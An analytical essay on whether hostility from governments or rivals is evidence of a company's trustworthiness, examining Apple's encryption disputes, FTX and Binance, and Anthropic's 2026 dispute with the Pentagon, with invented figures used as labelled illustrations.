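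The head of the cryptographic unit, which had led the search, was unhappy that the case against Apple had collapsed, and he asked the colleague who had brought in the vendor why he had done so. Amy Hess, a senior FBI official, had feared that the unit's head was keeping quiet about a solution in order to win a ruling against Apple. The inspector general found no evidence of that but concluded that the unit had not pursued every option.

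EFF (2018), a digital-rights group, said the report supported its suspicion that the FBI cared more about a legal precedent than about this phone. The evidence supports that suspicion more strongly for that one official than for the FBI as a whole, since another FBI unit found the vendor and the FBI used its method within days. If EFF is right, the FBI's hostility is even weaker evidence about Apple's character, because an agency seeking a precedent would pursue any manufacturer whose phone it couldn't open in a sufficiently shocking case. The lawsuit showed that Apple's lock was hard to break, but the evidence about Apple's character comes from how it responded.

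### From one refusal to a general virtue

Some admirers drew a large conclusion from the refusal. iMore's *Apple, the FBI, and your privacy under siege*, a commentary from the time, described Cook as "paving another brick on the sunlit path towards justice". Four years later, The Next Web's *Apple drops plan to encrypt iCloud backups after FBI protests* (2020) still mentioned the clash in explaining Apple's reputation for privacy.

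Apple's refusal is much stronger evidence that it would resist weakening the encryption on its phones in the United States than that it would protect privacy generally. The table shows why, using invented figures and three kinds of company that an observer initially considers equally likely. Its last two columns add a later event, Apple's decision to store the encryption keys of Chinese iCloud users in China.

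| Kind of company | Chance of refusing the FBI | Belief after the refusal | Chance of moving keys to China | Belief after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protects privacy everywhere | 0.9 | 50% | 0.1 | 12% |
| Protects the phones it sells | 0.8 | 44% | 0.7 | 76% |
| Gives way under pressure | 0.1 | 6% | 0.9 | 12% |

The first two kinds of company would both resist weakening their phones, so the refusal raises belief in the narrow conclusion from 67% to 94%. Because the refusal does little to distinguish between those two, belief in the broad conclusion rises only from 33% to 50%. The move to China then lowers belief in the broad conclusion to 12%, but lowers belief in the narrow one only to 88%. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows a similar gap between what the company refused and what its admirers may infer from the refusal.

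Apple's later conduct in the United States fits the narrow conclusion. In 2018 it changed the iPhone's software to block a method police used to break into phones through the charging port. After a gunman killed three people at a naval base in Pensacola, Florida, in December 2019, the attorney general publicly called on Apple to unlock two iPhones, and Trump, by then president, accused it of shielding "killers, drug dealers and other violent criminal elements". Apple did not unlock them. But the government had abandoned the San Bernardino case before any final ruling, so Apple never had to choose between writing the program and defying a court that had heard its arguments.

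### Data that Apple could read

Even in the San Bernardino case, Apple's refusal covered only the phone. The FBI had already obtained Farook's iCloud backups, the last of which was from 19 October, and Cook wrote in his letter that Apple handed over data in its possession when it received a valid warrant. Apple held the keys to those backups, so a careful reader in 2016 could have seen that its protection did not extend to them.

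In February 2018 Apple moved the keys for Chinese users' iCloud accounts from the United States to China. Nellis and Cadell (2018) explained in *Apple moves to store iCloud keys in China, raising human rights fears* that Chinese authorities had previously needed to go through American courts to get at those accounts. Now they could use their own legal system, in which police can issue warrants without a court's approval. Between mid-2013 and mid-2017 Apple received 176 Chinese requests for account information and, by its own count, handed over no content. It said it had argued against the new Chinese law, that it alone would control the keys, and that shutting iCloud down would have left Chinese users with less privacy. Chinese iPhones kept the same locks as iPhones elsewhere.

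Amnesty International's *When Profits Threaten Privacy* (2018) warned that Chinese law gave the government "virtually unfettered access" to data stored in the country. Nicas, Zhong and Wakabayashi's *A Hard Bargain for Apple in China* (2021) reported, from internal documents and interviews with 17 current and former Apple employees, that Chinese state workers ran the computers storing the data and that the encryption keys were kept in the same data centres. Apple replied that it had never compromised the security of its users in China or anywhere else. The dispute is about how easily officials could access the data, and the reports did not establish that they had. The Columbia Journalism Review criticised news outlets that continued to give Apple space to talk about its commitment to privacy.

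Apple also made a concession privately in the United States. Menn (2020), in *Apple dropped plan for encrypting backups after FBI complained*, reported that more than two years earlier, Apple had told the FBI that it planned to encrypt iCloud backups end to end. Only the user would then hold the key, so Apple could not hand over readable backups even under a court order. The FBI objected, and by the following year Apple had dropped the plan. In the first half of 2019, American authorities obtained backups or other iCloud content in 1,568 cases, covering about 6,000 accounts.

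Menn had six sources for the reversal but could not establish the reason for it. One former employee said Apple had decided not to "poke the bear anymore", meaning that it wanted to avoid another fight like the one in 2016. Another thought Apple might have worried about customers locking themselves out of their own data. *Apple Dropped Plans for End-to-End Encrypted iCloud Backups After FBI Objected* (2020), a blog post on the story, gives the second explanation some support by quoting earlier remarks, apparently Cook's, that Apple kept a key because some users lose theirs. If the first explanation is right, the fight that earned Apple its reputation for privacy also made it more cautious about protecting privacy. Google, which had fought no such public battle, announced a similar encrypted backup service in October 2018 without warning governments first.

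### Photo scanning and encrypted backups

In August 2021 Apple announced that American users' iPhones would check photos against a list of known child-abuse images before uploading them to iCloud. After about 30 matches, Apple's staff would review the pictures and report the user to a child-protection organisation. Critics used Cook's own argument against Apple, saying that once the matching software existed, a government could demand that it also search for political images. Apple promised to refuse, and its conduct in 2016 was a reason to believe it would, but its explanation in China that it must follow each country's laws raised doubt.

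Apple paused the plan within a month and abandoned it in December 2022. In 2023 an Apple executive made much the same argument as the critics, warning that scanning for one kind of content would open the way to mass surveillance. The plan is the closest to a counterexample to the narrow conclusion, because the phone itself would have checked the photos. But it would not have helped anyone get past the passcode, and it covered only photos being uploaded to iCloud, where Apple could already read them.

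In December 2022, Apple began offering Advanced Data Protection, the backup encryption it had reportedly shelved. The FBI objected publicly this time, but Apple went ahead. Users have to switch the feature on, and most do not, according to TechRepublic's *Apple Breaks Silence on UK Probe*.

### The British order

In early 2025 the British government secretly gave Apple a technical capability notice, an order to maintain the ability to help with warrants. Keenan and Basri (2026), in *The Ticker Tape*, recount press reports that the notice covered data protected by Apple's optional end-to-end encryption anywhere in the world. Apple stopped offering this option to new users in Britain on 21 February 2025 and challenged the notice at the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court for surveillance cases. Apple told British users that it had never built "a backdoor or master key" to any product and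 never would. British users lost the encryption option for ten kinds of data, including backups, photos and notes.

Both sides can accurately describe this outcome in their own favour. Apple did not build a backdoor that could have exposed users in other countries. But Apple holds the key to the backup of a British customer who buys an iPhone today, and must respond to a valid warrant. Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, concludes that Apple seems to have effectively complied by withdrawing the feature.

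American officials took Apple's side. Trump compared the British demand to "something that you hear about with China". Five years earlier, he had attacked Apple for refusing to unlock phones. An observer who judged Apple by Trump's opinion would have had to change their mind, although Apple was defending much the same position both times. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. The Financial Times reported in October that Britain had issued a new order in September.

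The tribunal's judges, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), record that the tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim after a change of circumstances and that Apple brought a second in July 2026. On 19 November 2026 they confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice, whose existence ministers had refused to admit for almost two years. They did not decide whether the notice was lawful, and both sides expect a hearing on that in the first half of 2027. As of 21 November, new British users still could not turn the feature on, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026). Apple has told existing users that they will have to turn it off themselves to keep their iCloud accounts, but has set no deadline.

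### Interest as a ground of reliability

The Justice Department meant its remark about Apple's brand as a criticism, but it should partly reassure someone buying an iPhone. A company that makes money from phones people believe to be secure has a reason to resist the next order too, whoever runs the company. The political theorist Russell Hardin based his account of trust on this idea, which he called encapsulated interest. He argued that we trust someone in some matter because they have a reason to take our interests into account, usually that they want to keep the relationship going. A company's commercial motive can therefore make it reliable.

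Reliability that rests on self-interest lasts only as long as the interest does. It falls short of trustworthiness, which includes keeping commitments even when doing so goes against one's interests. When Apple refused the FBI, it put nothing at risk comparable to its interests in China. Greater China brought Apple more than $40 billion in its 2020 financial year, almost 15% of its sales, according to *Data from Apple's Chinese customers held by state-owned company* (Pollack and Kern, 2021), and Apple makes many of its products there.

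A company that protects privacy for the sake of its reputation also gains only from protection that customers can see. When the FBI says publicly that it cannot open an iPhone, customers learn that the lock works. People outside Apple could not credit it for encrypted backups it had not announced, or blame it for dropping them, until Menn's sources disclosed the plan.

However, it is easy to attribute a company's decision to self-interest after the fact. If Apple had left China, people could have said that it was protecting its brand. Google announced encrypted backups four years before Apple did, even though it earns most of its money from advertising and might seem to have less reason to give up access to data. Apple's motives in the British case are also unclear. It has spent nearly two years fighting over a feature that most of its customers never switch on, which seems to be about more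 than short-term sales. But a defeat in London could encourage other governments to issue similar orders, so a company that cared only about selling phones might fight just as hard.

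## FTX, Binance and the regulators

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX became known for responsibility by asking the government for rules, whereas Apple had become known for privacy by fighting a government order. In 2021 and 2022, FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, told Congress that crypto trading needed federal oversight. He was misusing his customers' money throughout this period, while competitors and others with obvious motives attacked him.

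### Asking for rules

Much of FTX's appeal came from its contrast with Binance, the largest crypto exchange, which Changpeng Zhao ran. Binance claimed to have no headquarters, and regulators in several countries had warned the public about it. FTX hired former officials of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees US futures markets, and bought LedgerX, a small derivatives exchange that the CFTC already regulated. In October 2022 Bankman-Fried joked on Twitter about whether Zhao was still allowed to go to Washington. But FTX's main exchange was offshore too, in the Bahamas, and turned away American customers, who had to use a much smaller sister company, FTX US.

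On 8 December 2021 Bankman-Fried and five other crypto executives testified before the House Financial Services Committee. Harty (2021), in *Washington, D.C. is just getting started with crypto oversight*, wrote that the hearing was nothing like the "thunderdome-like throwdown" people had expected. The Digital Chamber's *House Financial Services Hearing* (2021) said the executives met curiosity "and even some encouragement". The Digital Chamber, a trade group, counted FTX as a member and had spent weeks meeting the committee before the hearing. Bankman-Fried asked for one rule book for both ordinary crypto trading and derivatives. After he described how FTX watched for manipulation, Representative Tom Emmer remarked that FTX seemed to be doing a lot to prevent fraud.

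FTX was not the only company at the hearing that wanted rules. Richards and Haggerty (2021), two lawyers who summarised the hearing, noted that many of the executives seemed to support new regulation. If honest and dishonest exchanges both ask for rules, the request has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and is little evidence of honesty.

In August 2022 a group of senators introduced the Digital Commodities Consumer Protection Act, which Bankman-Fried supported. It would have put trading in Bitcoin and similar assets under the CFTC and required exchanges to register and keep customers' assets separate from their own. Advocates of decentralised finance, in which software matches traders without a company in the middle, objected that such software could not register, so the bill would in effect ban it. Some accused Bankman-Fried of trying to outlaw his competition. The dispute was about whether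 software should need a licence, and a dishonest person could have taken either side as easily as an honest one. The critics' anger was therefore not evidence that FTX was trustworthy, even for an observer who thought them reckless.

Bankman-Fried's support for the bill was weak evidence of honesty, even though a thief should have feared its rule on customers' assets. He stood to lose very little by supporting it, because the bill had not passed and would mainly have governed exchanges serving Americans, and his support brought him goodwill immediately. Days after FTX went bankrupt, a reporter for Vox asked him whether his talk of good regulation had been mostly PR. He replied, "yeah just PR". AI companies that support regulation raise the same question of how much they stand to lose by it.

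The press helped build Bankman-Fried's reputation. That August, Fortune put him on its cover and asked whether he was the next Warren Buffett. Other journalists compared him to J. P. Morgan after he offered credit to failing crypto lenders. Few officials or journalists said outright that they trusted FTX because of who opposed it, but the way they treated his critics shows this inference more clearly.

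### Duffy's warning

In a normal futures market, a broker stands between the customer and the clearing house, which guarantees every trade. The broker checks the customer's credit, collects margin (a deposit against losses) and pays if the customer can't. FTX asked the CFTC to let it clear trades made with borrowed money without brokers. Customers would deposit margin directly, and software would recheck their accounts every 30 seconds. If an account ran short, the software would start selling the customer's positions at once, even at night or on a weekend.

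Terry Duffy, the chief executive of CME Group, which runs the largest American futures exchange, opposed the plan before the House Agriculture Committee on 12 May 2022. In a press release the day before, CME Group (2022) quoted him calling the plan "glaringly deficient". He warned that it could remove up to $170 billion of the capital that absorbs losses in these markets and eliminate standard credit checks.

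CME had a business to protect, but Duffy indicated that it would adapt if FTX's plan went ahead. Basar (2022), in *CME to Oppose FTX Clearing Proposal*, reported him as saying that a change in market structure would not stop CME from taking part in it. According to The Seam's *House Ag Committee Holds FTX Hearing*, he said at the hearing that he would have no choice but to offer something similar if the CFTC approved the plan. These remarks could mean that he opposed the plan on its merits, since he expected CME to adapt, or that he wanted to keep a competitor out for as long as possible.

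Some listeners focused on Duffy's motives. CoinDesk's *Derivatives' Old Guard Fights FTX Chief Over Plan to Cut Out Middlemen* (2022) described FTX as threatening the established industry's territory. SIFMA's *House Ag FTX Hearing* (2022), a securities trade group's summary, recorded Representative Ro Khanna and Duffy arguing over whether Duffy's testimony was truthful. Bankman-Fried told the committee that FTX had put $250 million of its own money into its guaranty funds. An industry veteran quoted in *CME chief’s arguments at FTX hearing raise eyebrows*, an article on the trade site Risk.net, found it incredible that Duffy preferred to rely on other people's resources.

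Other listeners took the warning seriously. The Block's *FTX’s CFTC proposal faces Congressional grilling, attacks from CME* (2022) reported that the committee's Democratic chairman, David Scott, called the plan an "emerging and worrisome threat" and that members of both parties had doubts. The futures industry's trade body, FIA, whose members include brokers that the plan would have bypassed, was milder than Duffy. Its president called the plan "innovative" and possibly "transformative" but also potentially risky. FIA's members had at least as much to lose as CME, so self-interest alone doesn't explain why Duffy was harsher.

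Duffy's opposition by itself was almost no evidence that FTX's plan was dangerous, because CME would probably have fought a competitor's safe plan almost as readily. His reasons still deserved attention, because other specialists could check what automatic selling would do in a falling market.

FTX's collapse did not test Duffy's warning, though it made him look prescient. He had attacked a clearing plan from LedgerX, which the CFTC regulated, and the fraud took place mainly at the offshore exchange. After the collapse, Duffy said he had privately called Bankman-Fried a fraud months earlier. If so, he was right about him, but the public had only Duffy's testimony about clearing to judge by.

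In that testimony, Bankman-Fried called FTX's approach to risk "sound and conservative", according to MLex's *US Democratic, Republican lawmakers alike voice doubts about FTX crypto derivatives clearinghouse*. But FTX had secretly exempted one customer on its offshore exchange from automatic selling: Alameda Research, a trading firm that Bankman-Fried also owned.

### Zhao's sale

Binance was an early investor in FTX. When FTX bought out Binance's stake in 2021, it paid partly in FTT, a token that FTX had created and whose price depended on confidence in FTX. A leaked balance sheet made public on 2 November 2022 showed that FTT made up about $5.8 billion of Alameda's $14.6 billion in assets. Much of Alameda's apparent wealth would therefore vanish if people lost confidence in FTX.

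Four days later Zhao announced on Twitter that Binance would sell its remaining FTT, worth more than $500 million, because of "recent revelations". He added that "we won't support people who lobby against other industry players behind their backs". He was a competitor with a grievance and stood to gain if FTX's customers left.

Bankman-Fried used this against Zhao. "A competitor is trying to go after us with false rumors," he tweeted the next day, adding that FTX was fine and had enough to cover what its customers held. The company was giving its own customers an adversary cue. He was right that Zhao was a competitor who wanted to hurt FTX, but FTX did not have the money to cover its customers' holdings.

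A customer didn't need to trust Zhao to act on his announcement. Suppose someone with $10,000 at FTX thought there was a 5% chance that the money was gone. Leaving it there meant an expected loss of $500, while moving it might cost $20 in fees. The leaked balance sheet was also better evidence than Zhao's reaction to it, and anyone could read the reports about it. Once a customer knew what was in the balance sheet, Zhao's hostility could add little further evidence, an effect Yudkowsky calls "screening off".

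A run can ruin an honest bank, because a bank lends out its deposits. FTX had told customers that it did not use their assets. If that was true, it could have paid every withdrawal and lost only the customers' business. It stopped paying withdrawals on 8 November. Binance provisionally agreed to buy FTX that day but withdrew the next, and FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. Binance faced its own run that December and paid out about $6 billion in three days.

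### Two rivals, both offenders

In November 2023 a jury found Bankman-Fried guilty on all seven counts, which included defrauding FTX's customers and Alameda's lenders (AllSides, *Bankman-Fried Appeals Fraud Conviction and 25-Year Sentence*, 2024). Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison in March 2024 and ordered him to forfeit $11 billion. Kaplan denied him a new trial on 28 April 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Sam Bankman-Fried’s Motion for New Trial Rejected by US Judge*, 2026). A federal appeals court upheld the conviction on 12 June, the same week Bankman-Fried applied for a presidential pardon (ABC News, *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case*, 2026). In September he asked the Supreme Court to take the case and throw out the forfeiture (Slashdot, citing CNN, *Sam Bankman-Fried, Former Crypto Billionaire, Appeals His Conviction*, 2026). The court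 does not appear to have ruled on this.

Bankman-Fried argues that his investments were sound and that customers would have got their money back. Molly White, who writes a newsletter about the crypto industry, notes that FTX's stake in Anthropic did become lucrative after the collapse and substantially helped to repay customers. The appeals court held that this made no difference, because he had defrauded customers as soon as he moved their money to Alameda, "regardless of how strongly he believed he might later return the money", according to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (2026). The stake is weak evidence about Anthropic's trustworthiness, since Bankman-Fried put money into hundreds of companies.

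In November 2023 Binance pleaded guilty to several charges, including failing to maintain an effective anti-money-laundering programme, and agreed to pay $4.3 billion. Zhao resigned as chief executive (Reuters, *Trump pardons convicted Binance founder ‘CZ’ Zhao*, 2025). He pleaded guilty to a related charge, served four months in prison and was released in September 2024.

President Trump pardoned Zhao in October 2025. The White House press secretary said that the Biden administration had prosecuted him "in their war on cryptocurrency" (Weiss, 2025). That is an adversary cue too, and it does not address his guilty plea. Critics of the pardon can answer with an ally cue, since Binance and Zhao had closely supported the Trump family's crypto company, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump pardons Changpeng Zhao, Binance founder convicted under Biden*. Payment Expert's *Trump pardons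 Binance founder Changpeng Zhao* (2025) noted that the pardon covered Zhao but not Binance, although he was still its majority owner. *Trump-Pardoned Billionaire’s Empire Hit by Record Heist* (Porter, 2026) reported that hackers stole $6.3 billion from Binance in October 2026. The theft raises doubts about Binance's competence but is not a sign of dishonesty.

Heider's rule of signs would have led people who disliked Binance in 2022 to like FTX. But evidence against one exchange should probably have lowered trust in the other, because both worked in the same lightly supervised industry. Suppose an observer thinks supervision is equally likely to be weak or strong, and that 60% of exchanges break the law if it is weak and 20% if it is strong. The chance that FTX is breaking the law is then 40%. If the observer learns that Binance has broken the law, weak supervision becomes three times as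 likely as strong, and the chance for FTX rises to 50%.

### What would have exposed the fraud

John Ray, who took over FTX to manage its bankruptcy, told a House committee in December 2022 that FTX had no internal controls or governance structure, that a few people controlled everything, and that the group had mixed customers' assets with its own (SIFMA, *HFSC FTX Hearing*, 2022).

The most direct check would have been to compare what FTX owed its customers with what it held for them. Many customers who thought they were wiring dollars to FTX were sending them to bank accounts that Alameda controlled. By the time of the collapse, about $8 billion was missing. Anyone with full access to the bank statements and customer balances could have found the gap.

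FTX had audited accounts, which reassured its investors. The Securities and Exchange Commission later accused the auditor, Prager Metis, of falsely stating that its work met professional standards and of failing to understand the risk in FTX's relationship with Alameda. Prager Metis settled without admitting or denying the accusations. A useful audit would have had to cover both FTX and Alameda.

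A working board could have demanded one, but Ray found that many companies in the group had never held a board meeting. Independent directors with access to the accounts could have asked why the exchange's owner also owned one of its largest traders, and whether that trader followed the same rules as other traders.

LedgerX comes close to a controlled comparison. It had the same owner and the same enemies as the offshore exchange, and Duffy attacked LedgerX's own plan, so someone judging by adversaries would have given both companies the same score. But CFTC rules required LedgerX to keep customers' property separate, and the agency's chairman, Rostin Behnam, told senators after the collapse that the property was still there.

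### Who could have known

Bankman-Fried's supporters can reply that almost nobody outside his inner circle could have discovered the theft. Alameda's exemption was in FTX's software, and he had assured Congress in writing that FTX kept customers' assets separate. Singapore's state investor Temasek spent about eight months examining FTX and still lost $275 million. Behnam said his team had met Bankman-Fried and his colleagues ten times, but the CFTC had no authority to inspect the offshore exchange. Members of both parties blamed the SEC for failing to protect consumers, though its power over a company in the Bahamas was also debatable.

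This is a fair defence of people who failed to detect a fraud, but a weaker one of those who vouched for FTX, because they could have known that nobody independent had checked its central promise. Bankman-Fried's ownership of both the exchange and Alameda was public knowledge. Large investors could have insisted on a board seat or an audit of Alameda before investing, and small customers could have kept less on the exchange.

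Access to FTX's code did more to help people find the problem than suspicion of the company did. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that LedgerX employees had come across Alameda's special treatment in the code months before the collapse and told their superiors. Duffy and Zhao had far stronger reasons to look for something wrong at FTX, but they could not read its code.

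## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for every lawful purpose. It risked much more than Sam Bankman-Fried had, since he risked very little by asking Congress for rules. The defence secretary had told the company how he would punish a refusal, and he and President Trump carried out the threat a day after it refused. Trump called the people at Anthropic "Leftwing nut jobs", and most Democrats took the company's side. On the day of the Pentagon's ultimatum, Anthropic also withdrew its best-known safety promise, which is separate evidence of how it behaves under pressure.

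### From contract to ban

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its public terms. They allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision. Neither side disputed this history, which Judge Rita Lin set out in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

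That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but kept the two prohibitions. From December to early March its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued about this by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. The emails became public at the end of June. In *Anthropic*, a news report on the emails, Constantin (2026) concluded that the two sides were really arguing over whether an AI lab can stop the military from using its models in these two ways.

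Most of Amodei's reasons in the emails were practical. Anthropic thought that Claude could not yet run autonomous weapons reliably and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible. Amodei wrote in January that the limits came from knowing how the models fail, "not second-guessing" the Pentagon's expertise. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

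The talks became harder when an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation, which press reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael later wrote that the question raised concern that Anthropic might disable its software. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the ban that the company did not object to that use of Claude.

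On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Amodei. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. Lin pointed out that using the act would treat Anthropic as essential to national security, while the designation would treat it as a danger.

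Amodei said on 26 February that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* reported that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, signed a deal with the Pentagon within hours. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI would uphold the same safety principles.

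The military went on using Claude during the phase-out. In *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem*, Fortune's Sharon Goldman (2026) cited a Washington Post report that Maven, a Palantir targeting system that incorporates Claude, helped to identify and prioritise targets in the American campaign in Iran. Anthropic's limits concerned weapons that act without people, and it had not objected to helping people choose targets, so the feud did not mean that Anthropic was keeping Claude out of wars. Anthropic also could not enforce its limits technically or see the Pentagon's prompts, so its refusal protected a contract term but gave no assurance about how the military used the model.

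### Two courts and two answers

Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In San Francisco, Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled against the government on 27 August. She found that officials had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising them, and that Hegseth had no adequate basis for the designation under the law at issue in her court.

By then the government had largely abandoned its claim that Anthropic could reach into a deployed model through a back door. Neither side disputed that the company could not access, alter or shut down Claude on the Pentagon's systems. The government's only remaining argument specific to Anthropic was "trust". It said it could not rely on the company to protect the integrity of its models because Anthropic had criticised the Pentagon and dealt with it in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".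 Officials were inferring that a company might sabotage its own product because it was hostile towards them. This inference is about as weak as concluding from the same hostility that the company is honest.

The government's own behaviour also cast doubt on whether it feared sabotage, since officials who did would probably not have kept trying to work with Anthropic. On 2 March Michael wrote a memo describing Anthropic as a hostile party and an unacceptable risk, and Hegseth signed the designation the next day. On the morning of 4 March Michael emailed Amodei a revised contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos.

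The appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on the other law. In April it declined to suspend the designation, in an order that The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reprints. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one, in an opinion that Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises. Judge Gregory Katsas read the law as covering anyone who might manipulate a product so that it fails. He thought Anthropic met this definition because it shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version. He saw no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because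 of its views on AI safety.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant the law for deceptive and subversive acts, not for a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government dislikes. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between obeying the secretary and being treated as a security threat.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant it, because that court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since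 2018. One designation is void and the other remains in force, but either could change on appeal.

Neither ruling establishes whether Anthropic is trustworthy. The First Amendment protects a dishonest company's criticism of the government as well as an honest one's, so Lin's decision is mainly evidence about the officials. Katsas upheld the ban without finding that Anthropic had been dishonest. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at the hearing in May he worried that the model was "unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it a "fundamental black box". Both remarks apply to every large language model, including those of the companies that replaced Anthropic.

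The judges disagreed over whether officials were reacting to Anthropic's refusal or to its public criticism. Anyone can read about both, so an informed observer learns very little more about the company from Trump's anger.

### Admirers and sceptics

Many people still responded to the anger, and Claude rose to first place in app downloads after the ban. Some of the new users probably wanted to reward Anthropic or punish OpenAI, while others may just have been curious about a product in the news, so the ranking measures attention better than it measures trust. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* later reported that the company had spent the winter and spring as the "darling" of the American AI boom while presenting itself as the industry's moral conscience.

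Amodei drew the inference himself in a memo to employees on 27 February, which leaked a few days later. He wrote that the Pentagon was hostile because Anthropic had not supported Trump, had supported AI regulation and had held its "red lines with integrity". Only the last reason reflects well on the company's character. The other two are political, and the more they explain the hostility, the weaker it is as evidence of integrity. The memo also called OpenAI's account of its deal "straight up lies". Amodei made that charge as a competitor on the day Anthropic lost the business, so it needs to be checked against the contract, just as Microsoft's complaints about Google needed checking.

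Anthropic's support in court is limited evidence of its trustworthiness, because most of its supporters had reason to oppose the government's use of this power against any contractor. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs on Anthropic's side from the American Civil Liberties Union, the libertarian Cato Institute, 149 former judges, a group of Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity. People with so little in common are unlikely to be copying one another, but they could all have signed the same briefs while thinking poorly of Anthropic. The trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment, and 38 people working in AI warned that the punishment would discourage debate about the technology.

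Sanders and Schneier (2026), two well-known commentators on technology and democracy, rejected the inference within days in *Don’t Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest*. They accepted that people could admire Amodei's stance but called it "primarily posturing". They argued that the best models are now so alike that users prefer the leading one to its nearest competitors only about six times in ten, so a reputation for morality is worth money, possibly more than the lost contracts. They added that Anthropic knew what it was agreeing to when it became a defence supplier and a partner of Palantir, a surveillance company.

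Their argument is a good reason not to treat the refusal as proof of virtue, but it doesn't show that the refusal was insincere, since a company can believe in a rule and also profit from keeping it. Anthropic's work for the military doesn't contradict its position either, because Amodei had argued openly that democracies should use AI to gain military superiority, and he objected to only two uses.

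### What the refusal cost

The refusal cost Anthropic little if only the contract is counted. The contract was worth at most $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year. Goldman reported in early March that Anthropic's annualised revenue, meaning its recent revenue projected over a full year, had passed $19 billion. The contract was therefore worth at most about half of one percent of Anthropic's annual revenue.

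Annualised revenue had also risen 36% in two weeks, an increase of roughly $5 billion, or fifty times the contract's yearly value. The dispute doesn't explain all of that growth, because the two weeks began before the ultimatum, revenue had already been growing very fast since the new year, and much of the demand was for Claude's ability to write software. Still, the figures show that Anthropic could afford to lose the contract.

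The designation was a far greater threat. Anthropic told the court that the full measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars" and remove between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related customers. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with worries about the ban. Axios noted that Hegseth's order, taken literally, would have stopped Nvidia from selling Anthropic the chips it depends on, because Nvidia also does business with the military.

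The extent of the harm to Anthropic is disputed. In April, the appeals court in Washington described it as a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions in lost business, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Investors nevertheless valued the company at $965 billion in May, and its shares began trading in November. Anthropic might have grown faster without the ban, so its success doesn't prove that the refusal did no financial harm.

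Whether Anthropic's refusal was a costly signal depends on what the company expected to follow from it on 26 February, after Hegseth had made his threat. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company expects refusing to cost it a $200 million contract, plus a one-in-three chance of losing another $3 billion. Its expected loss is $1.2 billion. If it expects admiring customers and recruits to bring in $500 million, a cynical company will accept the Pentagon's terms, while a sincere one that would give up $1 billion to keep its rule will refuse, so observers can use the refusal to tell them apart. If both expect admirers to bring in $1.5 billion, both will refuse, and observers will learn nothing about their sincerity.

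Sanders and Schneier in effect believe that Anthropic was in the second position, but they compared the brand's value with the lost contracts, not with the much larger losses Hegseth threatened. Few companies would be confident of gaining from a fight with the whole federal government. Still, Anthropic could reasonably hope that a court would block the harshest measures, as Lin did within a month.

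Before the ban, Anthropic made concessions in private, wrote respectfully and offered an orderly exit, which is some evidence that it did not want the fight. But Axios reported that defence officials thought Amodei's public statement was an attempt to impress his own employees, some of whom were upset about Venezuela, and engineers at competing labs. If they were right, giving in might have lost Anthropic staff it could not easily replace, so a purely commercial company might also have refused.

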